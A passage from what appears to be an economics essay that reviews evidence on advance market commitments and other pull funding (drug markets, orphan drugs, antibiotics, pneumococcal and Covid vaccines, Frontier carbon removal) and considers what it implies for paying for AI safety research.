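A larger change came with Medicare Part D, a 2003 law under which Medicare began to subsidise outpatient prescriptions in 2006. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2008) compared types of drugs by the share of their prescriptions that went to Medicare patients. After the law passed, companies put more drugs of the types with high shares into trials. For a type with the average share, 42 per cent, Blume-Kohout and Sood estimate increases of 31 per cent in Phase I trials,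 the first tests in people, and 60 per cent in Phase III, the large final ones. The response was weaker for cancer drugs, many of which Medicare already covered, and this makes it more likely that the new insurance caused the increases. Their published article, *Market size and innovation* (2013), added drugs still in laboratory and animal tests and again found significant increases.

The main weakness is that something else may have favoured older people's diseases after 2003. The Phase III estimate is also imprecise, because a typical group of drugs had only about three entering that phase each year. Some of the research also seems to have moved from elsewhere. Phase III trials fell below their earlier trend for drugs that few Medicare patients used, and total research spending across 108 companies barely grew in real terms between 2003 and 2005.

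If more revenue attracts research, less revenue should discourage it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows Medicare to negotiate lower prices for some drugs. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body, reports that companies started fewer trials of already approved drugs after the law passed, while government-funded trials did not decline (NPC, 2026). The fall was steeper for small-molecule drugs, such as most pills, which face negotiated prices after nine years, than for biological drugs, which face them after 13. One would expect this pattern if revenue matters. However, the council has an interest in the result, and these trials look for new uses of existing drugs, so they provide little evidence about whether companies have stopped inventing new ones.

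### Early research and new approaches

The response looks much weaker in early-stage research. Finkelstein found no detectable increase in preclinical trials or patent applications, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. The data on early work were poor, so she could have missed a modest effect. But the timing of the clinical trials also suggests that companies were reviving old projects. They responded within about a year, and in the first three years almost all the new trials came from companies that already sold a vaccine. Such companies often shelve a candidate after animal tests if they see no market for it, and can resume work on it when the market improves.

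Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2020), in *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, examined the originality of drug research after Medicare Part D. They classified each drug by its biological target and its effect on that target, such as blocking a particular enzyme, and counted how often companies had tried the same approach before. Between 2012 and 2018, the law was associated with 106 per cent more trials of the most familiar approaches but only 14 per cent more trials of approaches that nobody had tried at that stage. The smaller increase did not appear until 2015.

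Novel drugs may take longer to develop, although Dranove and colleagues had almost 15 years of data. They also note that Part D was a modest change for an industry with worldwide revenue of more than $1 trillion a year, and that a larger change might have led to more original work. Advocates of billion-dollar rewards could reasonably make the same point, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has tested a large enough market expansion.

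In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) looked at the underlying science. They matched papers and drug projects to 129 groups of diseases and compared groups with more and fewer Medicare patients. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure to Part D was associated with 20 per cent more drug development and 7 per cent more scientific papers, but the increase in papers was too small to distinguish from zero. For Alzheimer's disease, which mostly affects Medicare patients, the number of drug candidates in preclinical testing rose from about 20 to 60, while the number of papers continued on much the same trend as for inflammatory skin diseases, which affect far fewer Medicare patients.

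Company scientists were a partial exception. They published about 23 per cent more by the tenth year, but the increase came from papers connected with trials and products, not from basic research. University scientists hardly responded, and Byrski and colleagues suggest this is because they have other motives, such as curiosity, prestige and public grants, which a larger drug market does not change. Papers are an imperfect measure of research, but the result is consistent with Glennerster and colleagues' advice to use push funding for basic science.

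Larger markets affect somewhat earlier stages of research than Finkelstein found. Blume-Kohout and Sood found more preclinical work after Medicare Part D, and the figures for Alzheimer's disease also show an increase. A larger market can apparently bring more drug candidates into the laboratory when scientists already have some idea of what to try, but there is much less evidence that it leads to new ideas.

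### Relabelling under the Orphan Drug Act

Companies can also change how they describe their work without changing the work. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encourages treatments for rare diseases, which since 1984 has meant diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It gives companies seven years of exclusive sales and a tax credit for clinical trials. The credit originally covered half the cost of the trials, but Congress cut it to a quarter from 2018. Companies receive it whether or not the drug succeeds, so it is closer to push funding than to pull funding. The exclusive sales period rewards success, but most of these drugs already had patents that gave stronger protection.

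Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but did not qualify under the law. The law increased new trials for rare diseases by 68 per cent between 1984 and 1994. The effect was strongest in the first three years and then fell by more than half, which again suggests companies began by reviving shelved drugs. Yin had only three years of data before the law, so the earlier trend is uncertain.

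The increase lasted only for the more common rare diseases. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a tax credit lowers the cost of a trial but doesn't raise the revenue from a successful drug. When a disease has very few patients, even a cheaper trial may be unprofitable. This supports adding pull funding to push funding in the smallest markets.

Yin also found that companies divided common diseases into smaller ones that met the limit of 200,000 patients. They did this often when a disease was slightly over the limit and seldom when it already qualified. Some subdivisions may reflect better-targeted drugs, but doctors prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the small approved patient groups would justify. Yin estimates that about a quarter of the additional trials were for artificially subdivided diseases. At least a tenth of the law's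 apparent effect came from trials that would have happened anyway under another label. A later review, *The US Orphan Drug Act*, lists at least 14 discontinued products that companies brought back as orphan drugs.

A sponsor of AI safety work would face the same problem if it paid for anything that met a written definition of "safety research". A developer could describe part of its ordinary product testing in those terms and collect the money. Companies found ways around the drug rules even though regulators had a population figure to check, and a definition of safety research would be much less exact.

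### Antibiotics and payment without sales

More valuable products usually sell more, but new antibiotics are an exception. Bacteria develop resistance to a drug as doctors use it, so hospitals reserve the newest antibiotics for infections that older ones cannot treat. The more carefully they do this, the less the inventor earns. Achaogen, a Californian company, won US approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. An AMC that paid a top-up on each dose would help such a company, but it would also reward the company for selling as many doses as possible.

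In July 2022 England's National Health Service began paying a fixed subscription of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee does not depend on how many patients receive the drug, and the contracts can last up to ten years. In 2024 the government extended the scheme to the whole United Kingdom. Assessors now score each drug, and the company receives £5 million, £10 million, £15 million or £20 million a year depending on the score.

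A subscription is still pull funding, because only an approved drug qualifies. But the sponsor can no longer count on buyers to refuse a useless product, so much more depends on the assessors. Some AI safety tools would raise the same difficulty. A reliable way to shut down a dangerous system could be extremely valuable even if nobody used it, so paying for each use would be the wrong way to reward it.

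There was little evidence by 2026 that the subscriptions had changed what companies develop. They cannot have prompted the first two drugs, which regulators had approved before the contracts began. Only four years had passed since then, and development often takes more than ten. The World Health Organization counted 97 antibacterial agents in clinical development in 2023 and 90 in 2025, but Britain is too small a part of the world market for this decline to show that subscriptions fail. A contract for £10 million a year is worth £100 million over ten years, while Acemoglu and Linn cite a development cost of around $800 million per drug. A company could recover such a sum only if other rich countries made similar payments.

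### Priority review vouchers

The United States has also tried a reward that costs the government little cash. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a treatment for a neglected tropical disease has been able to receive a voucher that cuts the review time for another drug from ten months to about six. Congress later extended the programme to treatments for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as biological weapons. Companies may sell their vouchers, and buyers have paid as much as $350 million for one.

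Despite these prices, vouchers seem to have changed research very little. In a 2019 *Health Affairs* study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which drugs for rare childhood diseases entered clinical trials, although more of them progressed from Phase I to Phase II. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the few available studies in 2020 and reported little or no effect on drug development. One likely reason is that a company can earn a voucher by getting American approval for an old drug. Knight Therapeutics earned one in 2014 for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that India had approved in 2002, and sold the voucher for $125 million.

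### From drug markets to AI

The drug studies support part of the advocates' case. Companies respond to expected revenue, and quickly when a project is nearly ready. A developer with a half-finished monitoring tool might likewise complete it if a sponsor promised to buy it. The studies give much less reason to expect that promising payment would produce the basic understanding that sceptics think alignment research lacks.

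The size of the response in drug research cannot be applied to AI. An elasticity measures the percentage change in research for each 1 per cent change in an existing market, and the average drug category in Acemoglu and Linn's data had sales of about $3.9 billion a year. An interpretability finding that no customer buys has a market of zero, so a sponsor cannot express $1 billion as a percentage increase and use the elasticity to estimate what it would achieve. The $2.5 billion that Dubois and colleagues attach to one more drug cannot be used to price a safety result either, because it reflects the costs and failure rates of drug development.

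Drug companies also know that the Food and Drug Administration will judge their work and what kind of trial it will accept, and its approval lets them sell the drug. No equivalent body certifies that a model's goals are safe, so a developer would have to allow for the risk that judges reject a good result. A successful drug earns money for about 15 years, much of that time under a patent, whereas rivals can copy a published safety technique almost at once, and the technique may not work on the next generation of models. A developer would therefore probably value a promised dollar less than a drug company does.

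The supply of researchers may matter even more. Finkelstein doubted that the additional vaccine trials had displaced others, because a trial mainly needs money and volunteers, and drug companies could find both. Safety research needs experienced people, computing power and often access to unreleased models. If these are scarce, a large reward may raise salaries and draw researchers away from other safety projects long before it adds much to the total amount of safety research.

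## What vaccine purchase commitments achieved

The pneumococcal pilot is a more direct test of pull funding than the growth of American drug markets, because donors wrote an AMC and companies signed it. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion that year to subsidise a vaccine. The programme opened in 2009 and covered 73 poor countries. Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that helps such countries obtain vaccines, supervised it.

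The target vaccine was close to completion. Rich countries had used a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and vaccines that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. Companies mainly still had to build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries as well.

### How the fund worked

Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected the 73 countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a share of those doses could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the projected need, so each could claim $225 million.

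Each company received its $225 million as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, which brought the total to $7 a dose. At that rate, the money covered the top-up on about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 300 million that each company had to supply over ten years. The company received at most $3.50 for each remaining dose. Averaged over the whole contract, the top-up was worth 75 cents a dose.

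The $1.5 billion was only part of the cost. Gavi and the countries also paid the basic $3.50, of which the standard country copayment covered 20 cents. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first of two outcome evaluations that Gavi commissioned, reports that the AMC had paid out $851 million by March 2015. Gavi had spent a further $1.18 billion on the same vaccines.

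The contracts rewarded companies for adding capacity, as the pilot's economic advisers had recommended, but not for lowering their prices. A company that charged $2 a dose instead of $3.50 received a top-up of $5 a dose until its share of the top-up money ran out, so it received the same total top-up sooner.

### Supply and shortages

Supply to the 73 countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. The second outcome evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), carried out by the consulting firm Dalberg, gives these figures for the three suppliers at the end of 2020.

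| Supplier | Lowest price per dose | Top-up money received | Countries using its vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $2.90 | $698 million | 50 |
| GSK | $3.05 | $540 million | 9 |
| Serum Institute of India | $2.00 | $75 million | 1 |

The AMC probably caused some of this growth, but nobody knows how much. GSK told the evaluators that the promised volume and price had given it the confidence to invest $400 million in production, and Pfizer reported investing more than $100 million. However, both companies had planned some expansion before the AMC began, and GSK's new plant in Singapore also made vaccines for other markets. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the AMC had led each company to add more capacity for poor countries than it had already planned.

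Even so, there was too little vaccine for several years, especially in 2012 and 2013. One reason was that UNICEF, which ran the tenders, ordered less than the forecasts called for so that it could save part of the fund for a third manufacturer. Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded more slowly as a result. GSK also had production problems in 2013 that cut supply by 14 million doses. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimates in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and that 26 million children were born without access to it.

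Later the companies complained of the opposite problem, telling Gavi's evaluators that demand forecasts were consistently too high and that they had to store vaccine countries were not ready to use. The contracts guaranteed few purchases, so a company that relied on an optimistic forecast bore much of the cost. Both companies eventually used their own forecasts instead. This weakened the AMC, which was meant to make companies confident of finding buyers.

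### Coverage and the missing comparison

By 2018 nearly half of the children in the target group were receiving all their doses. Coverage would have been higher if India, by far the largest eligible country, had started before 2017 and in more than five states. Still, the new pneumococcal vaccines reached Gavi's countries about a year after they reached rich ones. The earlier one had taken nine years, according to Boston Consulting Group.

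To estimate the AMC's contribution, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi paid for both over roughly the same period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the poor countries Gavi supports by coverage worldwide. Those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If they had caught up at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million additional years of healthy life would have been lost.

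They chose rotavirus by ruling out the other five vaccines that Gavi was promoting. Three were old products, and many rich countries did not use the yellow fever vaccine, so worldwide coverage was not a useful measure. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, is given to older children, who are harder to reach.

The comparison still has problems. Rotavirus vaccine was also in short supply, possibly for reasons unrelated to the lack of an AMC. The measure can also mislead, because poor countries catch up faster when the rest of the world adopts a vaccine slowly. Many middle-income countries could not get Gavi's price and adopted the pneumococcal vaccine late or not at all, which held down the world average.

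Gavi's evaluators interviewed 71 people, reviewed more than 80 documents and compared the pneumococcal vaccine with vaccines for rotavirus, HPV and Hib, another cause of meningitis. Using a model of deaths from pneumococcal disease, they estimated that the pneumococcal vaccine had saved 752,000 lives over 11 years, and that it would have saved 346,000 if coverage had grown as slowly as it did for the Hib vaccine, or 288,000 at the rotavirus vaccine's pace.

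The AMC should not get all the credit for the difference of more than 400,000 lives. Donors had chosen pneumococcal disease partly because it killed so many children and vaccines were nearly ready, and both facts would have encouraged countries to adopt the vaccine anyway. Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer it, before donors pledged the money, and the WHO recommended it in 2007. The evaluators also found that few officials in the adopting countries had heard of the AMC. The officials' reasons for adopting the vaccine were the burden of disease, encouragement from Gavi and the availability of doses. The AMC was partly responsible for the availability of doses, and perhaps for some of Gavi's encouragement.

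Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no valid counterfactual for the AMC, including for the price companies would have charged without it or the push funding donors would have provided instead. The offer covered all of Gavi's eligible countries at once, so no similar group was left out for comparison. The first evaluators compared the eligible countries with somewhat richer ones, but the second evaluation team rejected this approach because the richer countries had stronger health systems and paid more for the vaccine.

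Kremer and colleagues argue that the AMC was probably still worthwhile. At the programme's initial prices, the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for about $83, which is so cheap that even a small chance that the AMC brought the vaccine forward would justify the money. This argument is reasonable for health spending, but it would be harder to make for AI safety, which has no accepted measure of how much a given result is worth.

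### Little effect on research

Both evaluations found very little evidence that the AMC had sped up the development of new vaccines. All five manufacturers that Gavi's evaluators interviewed said it had not noticeably accelerated their research. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines before the AMC opened. Boston Consulting Group had reached the same conclusion in 2015, after interviewing 57 people, and noted that earlier-stage candidates still faced technical and regulatory problems.

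The Serum Institute's vaccine is the most likely exception. It qualified for the programme in 2019 and reached the market in 2020, five years later than planners had expected. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the money held back for later tenders may have encouraged the company to continue. But the Gates Foundation had also given the company a grant in return for a confidential agreement on volume and price. This push funding may therefore have mattered as much as the AMC, or more. SK Chemicals dropped its vaccine after losing a patent dispute with Pfizer, a problem that a larger top-up would not have solved.

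The AMC did encourage a more modest kind of innovation. Pfizer and GSK both developed four-dose vials, which were cheaper and took up less refrigerated space. This required new formulations, further trials and WHO approval. One of the companies said it probably would not have made the investment without the AMC.

The pilot was a poor test of whether an AMC can start research on a distant target, so its failure to start such research is weak evidence that an AMC can't. The pilot gives more support to a sponsor who wants AI companies to adopt a monitoring tool that already works, or to adapt one for customers who can't afford the current version. It gives little support to advocates who want to buy a breakthrough in interpretability.

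### Was the price too high?

MSF regards the choice of disease as the first mistake. A pneumococcal vaccine already existed, and MSF believes poor countries lacked access because of its price, not because of too little research. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the donors' money and had no competitor for most of the programme. Their prices fell by only about 15 per cent in ten years. MSF argues that the designers set the price without enough information on production costs and could have paid less. It also worries that countries will be unable to afford the vaccine once they become too rich to qualify for Gavi's help.

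Gavi's evaluators accepted part of this criticism. According to Gavi's English summary of their report, the pilot was "relatively ineffective at driving price competition", probably because the Serum Institute arrived late and because of how the subsidy was designed. The donors had assumed that a third supplier would push prices down, and they had no other way to lower them when it came late.

The designers reply that the offer should be judged against the lowest price at which a company will take part, which can be much higher than the cost of making a dose. A company has to recover the cost of its factory, and it may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government paid $137. An offer that is too low may leave children without a vaccine, which is worse than wasting some of the donors' money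 on an offer that is slightly too high.

Kremer and colleagues calculated what risk of refusal would justify offering companies $3.50 a dose instead of $2. If donors could use any savings to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $500, the $1.50 saved on each dose would buy 0.003 years. A dose of vaccine provides about 0.063 years. At the lower price, it would cost the sponsors $3.55, including delivery and the average top-up, which would buy 0.007 years elsewhere. If the companies refused, the net loss would therefore be about 0.056 years per dose. Dividing 0.003 by 0.056 gives 5.4 per cent, so donors should offer $2 only if the chance of refusal is below that.

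The acceptable risk depends heavily on what else the money could buy. At $1,638 per year of healthy life, the average income per person in Gavi's countries, it is only 1.5 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent at $150, and to 89 per cent if donors could save a year of healthy life elsewhere for $83, the same cost as with the vaccine. The argument for a generous offer is therefore much weaker if donors have other very good uses for the money.

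Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. Both companies stayed in the programme when the price fell, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. So MSF is probably right that donors overpaid, but that does not mean donors should have offered $2 in 2009, when they did not know the companies' costs. MSF's proposal that manufacturers disclose those costs would help if companies agreed to it.

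The designers think the countries' 20-cent copayment may have been too high. Even on the assumption least favourable to abolishing it, doing so would have been worthwhile if vaccination had increased by 5 per cent. Full participation by India would have increased vaccination by an estimated 53 per cent. The copayment was also meant to screen out useless products, but this mattered less for a vaccine so close to market.

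### American orders for Covid-19 vaccines

Governments used advance purchases on a much larger scale in 2020. Under Operation Warp Speed, the United States ordered Covid-19 vaccines from six companies or partnerships before any had finished its trials. These contracts were with named suppliers for fixed quantities, whereas the pneumococcal AMC was an open offer.

Most of the contracts combined push and pull funding. Moderna received about $955 million for development, mainly for trials, and then an order worth about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer's contract was much closer to pure pull funding. The US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer took no American money for development, although the German government granted its partner, BioNTech, up to €375 million.

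American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. The near tie is little evidence of which type of funding works better, because the two companies had different needs. Pfizer was large enough to pay for trials and factories itself, while Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed money before it had anything to sell. A frontier AI developer would be in much the same position as Pfizer, but a small interpretability company would be closer to Moderna and might be unable to do the work if it were paid only on delivery.

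The orders probably did more for production than for research. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they build large production lines, because most vaccines fail. Under Warp Speed, they made doses while the trials were still running, and the government bore much of the risk. This approach cost money when a vaccine was late. Novavax, for example, won a $1.6 billion contract in July 2020, but American regulators did not authorise its vaccine until July 2022. The US Government Accountability Office reported in early 2021 that, despite the funding, manufacturers were short of factory capacity, materials and trained staff.

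It is hard to say how many weeks or months the orders saved, because Pfizer and BioNTech had begun testing vaccines in people before the American order and had every reason to expect enormous demand. Their vaccine brought Pfizer almost $37 billion in 2021, about 19 times the value of that first contract. The companies could also draw on many years of publicly funded science. Covid-19 therefore shows that companies can move very fast when they have push funding, firm orders and a huge commercial market all at once. A sponsor of AI safety research could supply the first two, but much of this work has no such market.

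### Why COVAX struggled

COVAX, an international programme led by Gavi, the WHO and two partners, tried to secure Covid-19 vaccines for countries that could not compete with rich buyers. Donors paid for 92 lower-income countries' doses through a fund called the COVAX AMC. According to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*, these countries were meant to get vaccines at the same time as wealthier ones. Itad, an evaluation firm, explains that money committed in advance was supposed to let manufacturers start production as soon as regulators approved a vaccine.

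Despite its name, the fund differed from the pneumococcal AMC. Gavi's evaluators point out that COVAX made separate deals with manufacturers instead of a single offer to the whole market. The WHO's rules also determined which country received which vaccine, whereas countries in the pneumococcal programme chose their own.

COVAX was competing for doses when factories could not yet make enough. Rich governments had money ready and signed contracts early, while COVAX still had to raise much of its funding. In the spring of 2021, India restricted vaccine exports during a severe outbreak, which cut COVAX off from the Serum Institute, one of its main suppliers. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered close to 1 billion, to 144 countries. 3ie reports that vaccination rates remained unequal even though poorer countries had priority for COVAX's supplies.

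COVAX nevertheless supplied 74 per cent of all doses in low-income countries, though only about 13 per cent of doses worldwide, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). By the end of 2023, 57 per cent of people in the 92 countries had completed their first course of vaccination. In low-income countries, however, only 36 per cent had received even one dose. Short shelf lives, late funding for delivery and public distrust of the vaccines slowed vaccination, and purchase contracts could do little to solve these problems.

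By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted. It renegotiated its firm orders and declined its options to buy more. This reduced waste, but RTI International notes that it raised doubts about how manufacturers would view such buyers in a future pandemic. In the pneumococcal programme, which guaranteed few purchases, manufacturers bore much of the cost when demand came late. A sponsor who orders an AI safety tool years in advance would have to settle in the contract who bears the cost if the tool is no longer needed, because the models it was designed for may be obsolete by the time it arrives.

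## What the carbon removal commitment achieved

Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine but could not afford it, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to buy carbon removal. Companies take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, for example underground, and the whole world shares the benefit. Polluters usually have a cheaper option. *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) puts the price of a permit to emit one tonne in the European Union at about $84, while most kinds of permanent removal cost several times as much. The lack of natural buyers makes carbon removal a closer parallel to much AI safety work than vaccines are.

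Frontier, the purchase commitment that Nan Ransohoff helped start, tries to supply the missing demand. (The name is unrelated to frontier AI developers.) The payments company Stripe launched it in 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey. *Frontier Recommendation* (2022), an assessment by Giving Green, which advises climate donors, reports that they pledged to spend $925 million by 2030. Buyers had spent only about $172 million on carbon removal up to August 2022. In June 2026 the group added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

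Google is one of the buyers, and Anthropic joined in June 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge*). Two frontier AI developers therefore already sponsor an AMC. They should understand how such contracts work, but their participation doesn't show whether a reward would change their own research.

### How Frontier buys

Frontier uses two kinds of contract. It offers young companies prepurchases, in which buyers pay in advance for a small amount of removal. In 2022 these were typically worth $500,000. If the company fails, the buyers lose their money, so a prepurchase is push funding in the form of a sale. Larger companies can sign offtakes, which set a price for future tonnes, and the buyers pay only on delivery. Offtakes are pull funding and account for most of the money. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) put the 2025 contracts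 at $264 million, of which $254 million was for offtakes.

Some companies move from one kind to the other. Vaulted Deep, a Houston start-up that injects organic waste into deep wells, sold Frontier's buyers just under 2,000 tonnes of carbon removal in 2023. Its chief executive, Julia Reichelstein, told Latitude Media, an energy news site, that this deal helped the company raise $8 million. She thought Frontier's technical review mattered more than the size of the sale, because it acted as a stamp of approval. After Vaulted Deep delivered those tonnes, the buyers agreed in 2024 to pay $58.3 million for another 152,000.

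To qualify for Frontier's commitment, a method must be able to store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a plausible path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. Nobody can measure a future price, so Frontier relies on its staff and more than 60 outside reviewers to judge which methods might meet these targets. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that suppliers apply and Frontier then vets them. Frontier also agrees a separate price with each supplier, whereas the pneumococcal AMC offered the whole market the same terms.

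This makes Frontier's decisions less predictable for suppliers, but it lets the buyers change their minds. They have bought from several companies that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, but Frontier now expects this method to cost $200 to $300 a tonne even at very large scale, well above its limit. It says the method needs a breakthrough in energy efficiency or strong support from buyers to become a major part of its portfolio.

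### How to verify a tonne

Carbon removal is fairly easy to measure when a facility captures carbon dioxide and pumps it underground, because the facility can meter the gas. Enhanced weathering is harder to measure. Companies spread crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide over time, and estimate the removal from soil samples and models. Companies that make seawater more alkaline, so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, depend on ocean models.

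Frontier says no independent registry had rules for permanent removal in 2022. It worked with CarbonPlan, a research non-profit, on a framework that set out what was uncertain about each method. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods. However, *Voluntary demand for CDR* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) finds that measurements of weathering and ocean methods are still very uncertain and that few independent scientists have checked how the methods perform in practice. Slow verification was also one reason some deliveries were late in 2025.

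Frontier's buyers wanted to count tonnes of carbon dioxide, a well-defined unit, and still needed several years to arrange for others to do the counting. A sponsor of interpretability research would have to decide what to count before making similar arrangements.

### Deliveries and prices

Frontier's public dashboard, *Progress* (2026), gives the totals for October 2026 and the increases since November 2025. Subtracting the increases from the totals gives the November figures. Latitude Media reported the 2024 figures.

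| | Mid-2024 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | More than $300 million | $578 million | $679 million |
| Tonnes contracted | Nearly 600,000 | About 1.59 million | About 1.84 million |
| Tonnes delivered | 1,716 | About 28,000 | 91,837 |
| Share delivered | 0.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% |

Much of the remaining 95 per cent could still be delivered. Many contracts run until 2030 or later, and more than two-thirds of all deliveries so far came in the last 11 months. But Frontier warns that some tonnes may never arrive. In 2025 many suppliers were late or delivered less than they had promised, because equipment performed poorly at larger scale or underground storage was not ready. At the average contract price, the tonnes delivered so far would be worth about $34 million, so most of the $1.8 billion is still only promised.

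That average price is about $370 a tonne, nearly four times the $100 goal, but prices vary widely between suppliers. Charm Industrial agreed to remove 112,000 tonnes for $53 million, or about $473 a tonne, while Heirloom's price is nearly $990. The contracts added since November 2025 average about $415, so the price isn't clearly falling, although the mix of methods also changes from year to year.

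Frontier's strategy depends on early sales making later ones cheaper, as happened with solar panels. Meissner and colleagues looked for this effect in contracts for 43 million tonnes from the whole market, a little over a third of which disclosed a price. They estimate that prices fall by only about 1 per cent each time the volume doubles. At that rate, getting from $370 to $100 would take about 130 doublings, which is impossible. For power plants that burn biomass and capture the emissions, they estimate a fall of 8 per cent per doubling, but the same drop in price would take about 16 doublings, or a 50,000-fold increase in output. These estimates use agreed prices for future delivery, not measured costs, and some early sellers may have charged too little. They are a good reason to doubt the $100 goal, but they don't show that costs cannot fall faster.

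Other buyers have received a much larger share of the carbon removal they ordered. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) found that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier's members accounted for 17 per cent of contracted tonnes but 90 per cent of those delivered. The main reason is biochar, a charcoal-like material that companies make from plant waste and often add to soil. It made up 80 per cent of deliveries in 2025, and Johnstone and colleagues put its average price that year at $136 a tonne. According to Giving Green, Frontier's rule on storage time excluded biochar because the carbon may not stay stored for 1,000 years.

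Frontier chose technologies that were far from ready, and one drawback of that choice is slow delivery. Frontier is a better test than the pneumococcal pilot of whether an advance market commitment can help develop something new, but by 2026 it was too early to know the answer.

### How much is additional

Frontier argues that it has already changed the industry. It counts about a dozen removal companies in 2022 and hundreds in 2026. The projects its suppliers began building in 2025 should eventually remove 1.4 million tonnes a year, up from about 600,000 tonnes for those begun in 2024. Frontier was also the first customer to sign an offtake agreement with five of the seven companies that received one in 2025.

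The number of companies is weak evidence, because new companies are hard to find until they raise money or announce themselves. The technical annex to The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal, an international scientific assessment, reports that the previous edition found only 18 per cent as many companies founded in 2023 as the new edition did. A count from 2022 probably missed many companies too, which would make the later growth look larger than it was.

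The new projects are better evidence, but Frontier was not their only source of money. The consultancy cCarbon put grants to the sector at $4.5 billion and private equity at $4.9 billion, each more than six times the value of Frontier's contracts. XPRIZE also ran a carbon removal contest. Meissner and colleagues note that the five countries with the most contracted removal all have or recently announced policies that support demand, including tax credits in the United States and Canada and public tenders in Denmark and Sweden. One of the largest projects in Frontier's total is a plant that Stockholm Exergi is building in Sweden. Frontier may have helped, but it can't claim all of that capacity as additional.

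Frontier requires suppliers to show that their carbon removal would not have happened anyway. This rule applies to each tonne of carbon removed, so meeting it does not show that the commitment was necessary. A plant may remove carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air, but its owner might have built it for Microsoft if Frontier had never existed.

The wider evidence on innovation is mixed. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that funding for removal start-ups has grown, if unsteadily, while climate funding as a whole has declined. But high-value patents have declined, and companies have built only about 20 per cent of the capacity they planned in recent years. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that total investment recovered in 2025, yet American University's *Observations from CDR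 in 2025* (2026) describes start-ups closing that year before they had delivered anything, and others struggling to raise later rounds. This may be because four companies received 72 per cent of investment.

There is little independent research on Frontier itself. In 2022, Giving Green was confident that Frontier would support research and bring in new sellers, but had low certainty about how much it would influence the market. *Closing the Carbon Removal Gap*, a master's thesis by Jensen and Bressendorf-Jakobsen, relied on interviews, which can show what people in the industry think but not what would have happened without the commitment. Frontier has reviewed more than 500 companies, so a researcher may be able to test its effect better by comparing those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The sponsor of an AI safety commitment could plan such a comparison from the start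 by keeping its reviewers' scores.

Frontier probably made a real difference in its first two years, when its pledge was several times larger than all previous spending and Microsoft had not yet placed its largest orders. It plausibly also made a difference for methods that few others would buy. In 2025, for example, it found only a handful of teams working on ways to grind up alkaline rock and leave it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide, and it paid one company for early work. But nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect was.

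### Reliance on Microsoft

Microsoft, which buys separately from Frontier, dominates this market. *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news agency CNA, put Microsoft's purchases at about 37 million tonnes, or 75 per cent of all engineered removal. Microsoft's share is between 78 and 90 per cent in other datasets. Frontier is the second-largest buyer, with about a twentieth of Microsoft's volume.

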